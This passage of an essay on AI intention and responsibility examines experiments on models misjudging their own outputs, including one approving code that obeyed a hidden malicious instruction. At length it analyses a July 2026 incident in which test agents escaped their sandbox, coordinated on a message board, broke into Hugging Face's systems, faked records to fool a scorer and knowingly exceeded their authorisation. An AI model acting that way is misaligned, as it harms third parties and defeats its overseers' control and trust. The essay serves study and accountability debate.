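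Some of the models that noticed the odd word took the blame for it. One said it had been trying to be playful. Another, whose answer about the days of the week ended with "Rowboat", apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" This is the same mistake as apologising for "bread", except that nobody had asked these models whether they had meant the word. Others attributed the word to a typing error by the user.

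Cetoli also found that, in all 19 models, the words after a switch were more surprising on average than those in an undisturbed answer. He concludes that the models register the interference even when they don't mention it. The rise in surprise does show that they register something, but it doesn't show that they treat the switched word as someone else's, because a stray "canoe" would make the following words harder to predict in any text.

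The low rate of explicit reports is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. To report that "the" was being replaced, a model would have to write "the", and the program would replace it again. One model's attempt came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." Someone who kept finding "lantern" in her letters would probably suspect her own mind or her keyboard before suspecting that a stranger was rewriting them as she wrote. Cetoli tested 19 models, which did not include the leading commercial ones, and used other language models to classify the replies.

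### Marking one's own work

A model may also treat its own acts differently without saying who did them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code or take other actions and then rate the result for correctness or risk. The models sometimes rated an action in the same conversation, just after taking it, and sometimes in a new conversation, where it appeared as something the user had sent.

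Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document.

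The bias was stronger for bad work than for good. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, there was a 99 per cent chance that it would rate a randomly chosen piece of working code above a randomly chosen failure. The chance fell to 92 per cent when it rated the code in its next reply, and to 89 per cent when it did so in the same reply as the code. GPT-5 noticed the errors in the new conversation, so we can't explain the drop by saying that it overlooks the same errors when rating its code as when writing it.

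The researchers also inserted GPT-5's code into Claude Sonnet 4's side of a conversation, as if Sonnet had written it. Sonnet's figure stayed at 99 per cent, so placing code in a model's side of the conversation was not enough to make the model lenient. Leniency usually depended on whether the model had actually written the code, which suggests that models respond to the difference even when nobody asks them about it. In some tests involving emails and pop-up warnings, however, models were lenient towards actions that somebody else had inserted.

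Just telling a model that it had written a piece of code hardly changed how it rated the code. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure code in new conversations and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. Williams's lorry driver, by contrast, would be horrified as soon as the police told him what he had done, even if he had not noticed it at the time.

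## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: what the AI agents did on purpose, and who answers for it

The models in these experiments had to account for a word, a reply or a piece of code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did something much larger. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. (An AI agent, in this sense, is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

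According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task required an agent to get into a target program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

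OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records but kept the right to remove confidential details from what they published. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off by OpenAI for the test.

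Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because the weakness the agent was told to use did not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Asking the agents why

Anscombe would want to ask the agents why they were breaking in. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. Instead, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting.

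The transcripts are strong evidence against Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. If the agents hadn't known, they could have rejected Anscombe's question by saying that they were not aware they were hacking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, but they saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

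The two reports explain the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks their work.

Their reason is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not obtained the flag through the intended weakness. So they needed to make it look as if they had, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

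Still, the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and one agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
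| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents wanted both of the top two things in the table, and a record of somebody else's successful attempt would have served either purpose. The classifiers ranked the scorer first for about 60 agents and solutions or records first for about 30, but Wijk and colleagues say these motives were often hard to tell apart. As with the two reasons for poisoning Charles, counting mentions won't show which motive an agent acted on.

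Van Miltenburg's test for the two gardeners and the formal tests of intention for machines would help more, because they depend on what would have made the agents stop. There is a little evidence about that. One agent, which had handed out hundreds of assignments to others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

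OpenAI could have run a better experiment. The agents feared a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI wasn't checking how they had obtained their flags, so any of them could have passed by handing one in. If OpenAI had told some of the agents this on 10 July and they had all submitted their flags and stopped, we would know much more about their motives than we can learn from the table.

### The embezzler's diary

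There are some reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. Many of them tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, which they apparently thought the scorer wouldn't read, and they wrote quite openly there about cheating. Wijk and colleagues also mention that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, and a model has less reason to disguise its reasoning if nobody rewards or penalises it for what it writes.

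The reasoning also comes before the act, whereas Claude explained why it had meant to say "bread" only afterwards. If an agent writes that the way into Hugging Face matters more than its current project, and then switches projects, what it wrote probably helped cause the switch. In that respect the reasoning is more like the shopper's list than the detective's notebook.

But it may leave out other causes. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes used improvised channels to collaborate with other agents during training, and that training had reinforced this. So an agent might have joined the attack largely because it was disposed to join in whatever other agents were doing, while writing only about the scorer. Similarly, a man may go to a demonstration because all his friends are going, but think only about the government on the way.

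The figures in the table are weaker evidence than the quotations. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the results carefully. They noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained steps that an agent had faked, although all the fakes they found were small tests. It would therefore be unwise to conclude much from the difference between 97 and 89. The claim that agents knew they were out of bounds depends less on the classifiers, because several agents wrote that they were.

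The agents' actions also support the claim that they wanted to fool the scorer. Some ran experiments on the scorer that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and sent the results to the others. This is hard to explain if they were only trying to solve their own tasks.

### What they did on purpose

Suppose for the moment that the agents had aims. We can then arrange those aims as Anscombe arranged those of the man at the pump. The agents sent commands to get into Hugging Face's servers, got into the servers to find records of the test, and wanted the records so that they could learn about the scorer, fool it and pass. The break-in was therefore intentional under the description "getting into Hugging Face's servers", since that was a means to something they wanted.

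The later steps are less clear. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no definite idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting and share it. Many of them may only have hoped that the break-in would help them pass, much as the man at the pump only hopes for utopia. The 44 agents that were exploring in case something turned up come close to answering "No particular reason", and Anscombe still counts that answer as accepting the question "Why?"

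None of the agents fooled the scorer they had in mind, because it didn't exist, but they could still have intended to fool it. In the same way, a burglar can intend to steal jewels from a safe that turns out to be empty.

The agents also knew that they were exceeding their authority, but they did not want this for its own sake or as a means. Finding the same records on a public page would presumably have served them just as well. On Anscombe's view, exceeding their authority was a side effect of what they intended, like the deaths caused by the man who only wanted his pay. Ordinary speakers would probably say that the agents did it intentionally, as they said of the chairman who harmed the environment.

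The agents were probably unaware of other true descriptions of the break-in. For example, OpenAI calls it the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. The agents probably made history unintentionally, just as the man at the pump unintentionally made a face appear on the rockery.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is true if "goals" means OpenAI's purpose in setting the test, which was to find out whether the agents could exploit a particular weakness. The agents gave up on that purpose or never cared about it, but they were trying to pass the test.

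At least one agent refused to take part, reasoning that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay away. Another, though it was itself working from a hacked system, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because this would have been social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In a third case, an agent decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. These cases show that such a model could do something other than attack in that situation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack, but Aristotle would not say that the impossible task forced them to, as a wind forces along a person it carries away.

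### Promises on the message board

The AI agents may not have had aims. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not author anything. On his view, only an agent that can commit itself to an act and take it as its own can be morally responsible. This requires mental states that are about something *for the agent itself*, a property he calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake.

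Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer. It picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Chance does not make anyone an author, he argues, even if the variation may look like choosing. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning first. A model that produces several explanations and selects the most common one has not weighed them as reasons or endorsed the one it selects. Responsibility therefore stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

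Keshet is surely right that randomness isn't authorship, but his description of training is out of date for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He says that models learn by predicting text people have written and never generate their own text during training. The research model also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy it, and got a reward. The research model's states were therefore selected partly for what they brought about, which makes them less like the detective's notes.

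Keshet could reply that engineers also adjust a thermostat until it keeps the room warm, and that the warmth matters to them and not to the thermostat. This seems to me the strongest way to put his central point, that the score on ExploitGym mattered to OpenAI rather than to the agents.

The message board contains a harder case for him. One agent had promised the others to run an experiment that would almost certainly cost it any chance of passing. When the time came, it tried to put the experiment off by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, because the result would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away the time it had left, but that fairness was in favour of going ahead, and concluded, "We'll honor." (Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it did.)

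Keshet says that someone who means to keep a promise understands it as something she is committed to, and can recognise later whether she has kept it. The agent at least wrote as if it understood this. Keshet can answer that a system trained on human writing will produce what people tend to write when reminded of a promise. That is true, and a good reason not to be too impressed. But children also learn to make and keep promises by copying other people, and nobody concludes that they never commit themselves to anything. We need to know whether anything besides the latest message it had read kept the agent on course, and we can't tell that from the transcript.

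### The drinks machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between intrinsic and derived intentionality. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and is moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight sets it off. Whether the machine's state now means "quarter" or the local coin depends on what people are using the machine for. Dennett thinks human thoughts are not different in kind, because evolution gave our brains their functions just as people gave the machine its own.

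On his view, something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming it has them. Anyone defending Hugging Face on 12 July would have done well to ask what the intruders wanted and knew, since trying to calculate the probability of each word they would generate would not have helped. Functionalists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They say a state is an intention if it does what intentions do, such as fixing a course of action and guiding the steps towards it, whatever the state is made of.

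Both views risk being too generous. We can predict a thermostat by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees, and Dennett is willing to say that it does, in a very thin sense. He can add that we gain hardly anything by saying so, because a simple mechanical description works just as well, whereas nobody has such a description of 700 agents dividing up the work of an attack. This is reasonable, but a critic like Keshet can still say that we learn from successful prediction how to deal with a system, not whether it can answer for what it did.

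Keshet seems right that the agents are not morally responsible for breaking into Hugging Face, but that does not show that they didn't do it on purpose. Frankfurt's spider moves its own legs, and nobody blames it for where it goes. A small child may take a biscuit intentionally before she is old enough to be responsible for taking it.

### Quantities and licences

Agency may be a matter of degree. In 2023, Alan Chan and his colleagues described systems as *increasingly* agentic the more they can reach a goal without being told how, affect the world without a person in between, pursue objectives, and plan over long periods. The agents in July showed the first two to a high degree, and their pursuit of an objective is also well documented. Their planning was uneven, since some spent days on elaborate projects whose usefulness they had not established.

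This is a helpful way to describe the agents, and it explains why comparing them to a thermostat or a human burglar seems wrong. But it doesn't specify which features a system must have, or how much of each, to count as having done something. A defender of this view can reply that there may be no exact amount, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle think that the whole approach is mistaken. On their view, agency is a standing that people give one another, which comes with being held to account, rather than something an individual has more or less of. They borrow the phrase "social licensing" from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who propose to study when people start treating a machine as an agent. Some languages, such as Samoan, can mark agency in their grammar, with a particle that marks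 "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" but not in "the boy fell".

Timaite and Castelle therefore warn that if companies persuade the public that their models are agents, people may blame the models, rather than the companies, for harm.

The warning is sensible, but it isn't clear that agency can consist only in what people ascribe. If everyone in a village blames a woman for the hailstorm that ruined the harvest, they are treating her as the agent of the hail, and they are wrong. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the villagers are wrong about the physical cause of the hail, but that she really does have to answer for it, which puts her in danger. This reply works for accountability but is less convincing for acts, since we also want to say that she did not *do* anything to the harvest.

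People can call a system an agent without excusing its maker. On 29 September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." In law, an agent is traditionally someone who acts on behalf of another person, who is often responsible for what the agent does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group is asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

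### A gap in responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would leave some harms with nobody to blame. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it, which requires being able to predict and change its behaviour. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour in response to experience, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame them for what it does. If the machine is not a fit target for blame either, there is a responsibility gap.

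The break-in looks like a good example. No engineer chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents found weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face knew about.

Sven Nyholm, a critic of Matthias, points out that people usually set such machines' goals, supervise them and can switch them off, so it is more natural to see the machine as a junior partner than as an agent on its own. Daniel Tigard, another critic, argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle the new cases. Someone can also *take* responsibility for what she did not control, as the lorry driver may want to do something for the child's parents.

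For OpenAI, though, a simpler reply is that a person can predict the kind of thing that will happen without predicting the details. Somebody who lets a tiger loose in a town can expect it to bite someone without knowing whom. Al-Ghazali's man who threw his victim into the fire wanted him dead, and nobody at OpenAI wanted anything of the sort, but people who light a fire and leave it unattended are also responsible for the damage it does.

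OpenAI had warning signs before the break-in. According to the OpenAI report, agents in training had begun to leave notes for one another in May, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents caused an outage, and investigators found that they had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier.

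So Matthias's condition may not be met. OpenAI could not have known how the agents would get into Hugging Face, but it knew that agents taking the same test had escaped their limits a few days earlier. It ought to have known more, like the summer camp counsellor who skipped the meeting about allergies.

### What a company knows

It is harder to say who at OpenAI ought to have known. The people on duty in June knew about the improvised message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped that it existed or why it mattered. Both groups may have a partial excuse.

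Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011). One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but the courts did not convict any individual. List and Pettit think that in such cases we should also hold the company itself responsible. A group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

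They argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers have a rule to halt a test if and only if the agents are communicating in secret and this is dangerous.

| | Are the agents communicating? | Would that be dangerous? | Halt the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
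| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but if the group adopts the majority view on every question, it believes that the agents are communicating, that this is dangerous, and that it should not halt the test, which breaks its own rule. To be consistent, the group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. If it lets the first two answers decide the third, it will halt the test even though two of the three managers oppose halting it. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own in a modest, unmysterious sense.

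List and Pettit want to blame companies as well as individuals, because blaming only individuals would let people organise themselves so that nobody is ever at fault. That seems right, though one may object that punishing a company really punishes its employees and shareholders, many of whom did nothing wrong. Fining the company also gives its members a reason to ensure that what the staff on duty learn reaches the people who can stop a test.

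Their account creates a problem for anyone who holds the company responsible because the agents can't be. A company has no feelings or thoughts apart from those of the people in it. If it can be responsible because it is organised to form judgements and act on them, a sufficiently well-organised machine might qualify too, a parallel List himself has written about. Keshet could reply that a company's understanding comes from people who really do understand. The two also differ in practice, because a company has money and can change its procedures, whereas most of the agents in July were gone when their runs ended.

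The agents on the message board resembled a crowd that had developed some customs more than a company, because they had no settled way of forming a collective view. They had conventions for assigning work, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans, and one agent wrote that it should obey the "collective". But in one case an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence for consent. Other agents ignored requests to wait.

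### A bereavement fare and a statute

Courts can decide cases like this before philosophers settle these questions. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page of the website made clear, and the airline refused to pay.

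Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

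The tribunal did not ask whether the chatbot had told Moffatt something in the full sense or had only produced a string of words, and its reasoning would have been the same for a misprint.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies even if the AI acted much more independently than a chatbot that gets a fare wrong, as a group of agents does when it spends days breaking into a company.

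The statute creates no new liability, and the plaintiff still has to prove her case. The defendant can still bring other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people. A company in California can no longer argue that the machine did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was always the more serious of the two parts of Matthias's argument.

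Foreseeability is also at issue in the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and says it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

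These accusations are that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without enough supervision and misled the public. A judge could accept or reject them without deciding whether the agents had intentions. The law has long treated the keepers of dangerous animals similarly. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its owner has to pay regardless of why the tiger attacked.

The question is harder to avoid in criminal law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer crime, a person commits an offence by *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The agents wrote that they had no authorisation and went ahead, but the law does not recognise them as persons who can commit a crime. The people at OpenAI can commit one, but there is no sign that any of them intended to get into Hugging Face. A prosecutor would need to show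 that a person she could charge had that intention, or she could look for an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence.
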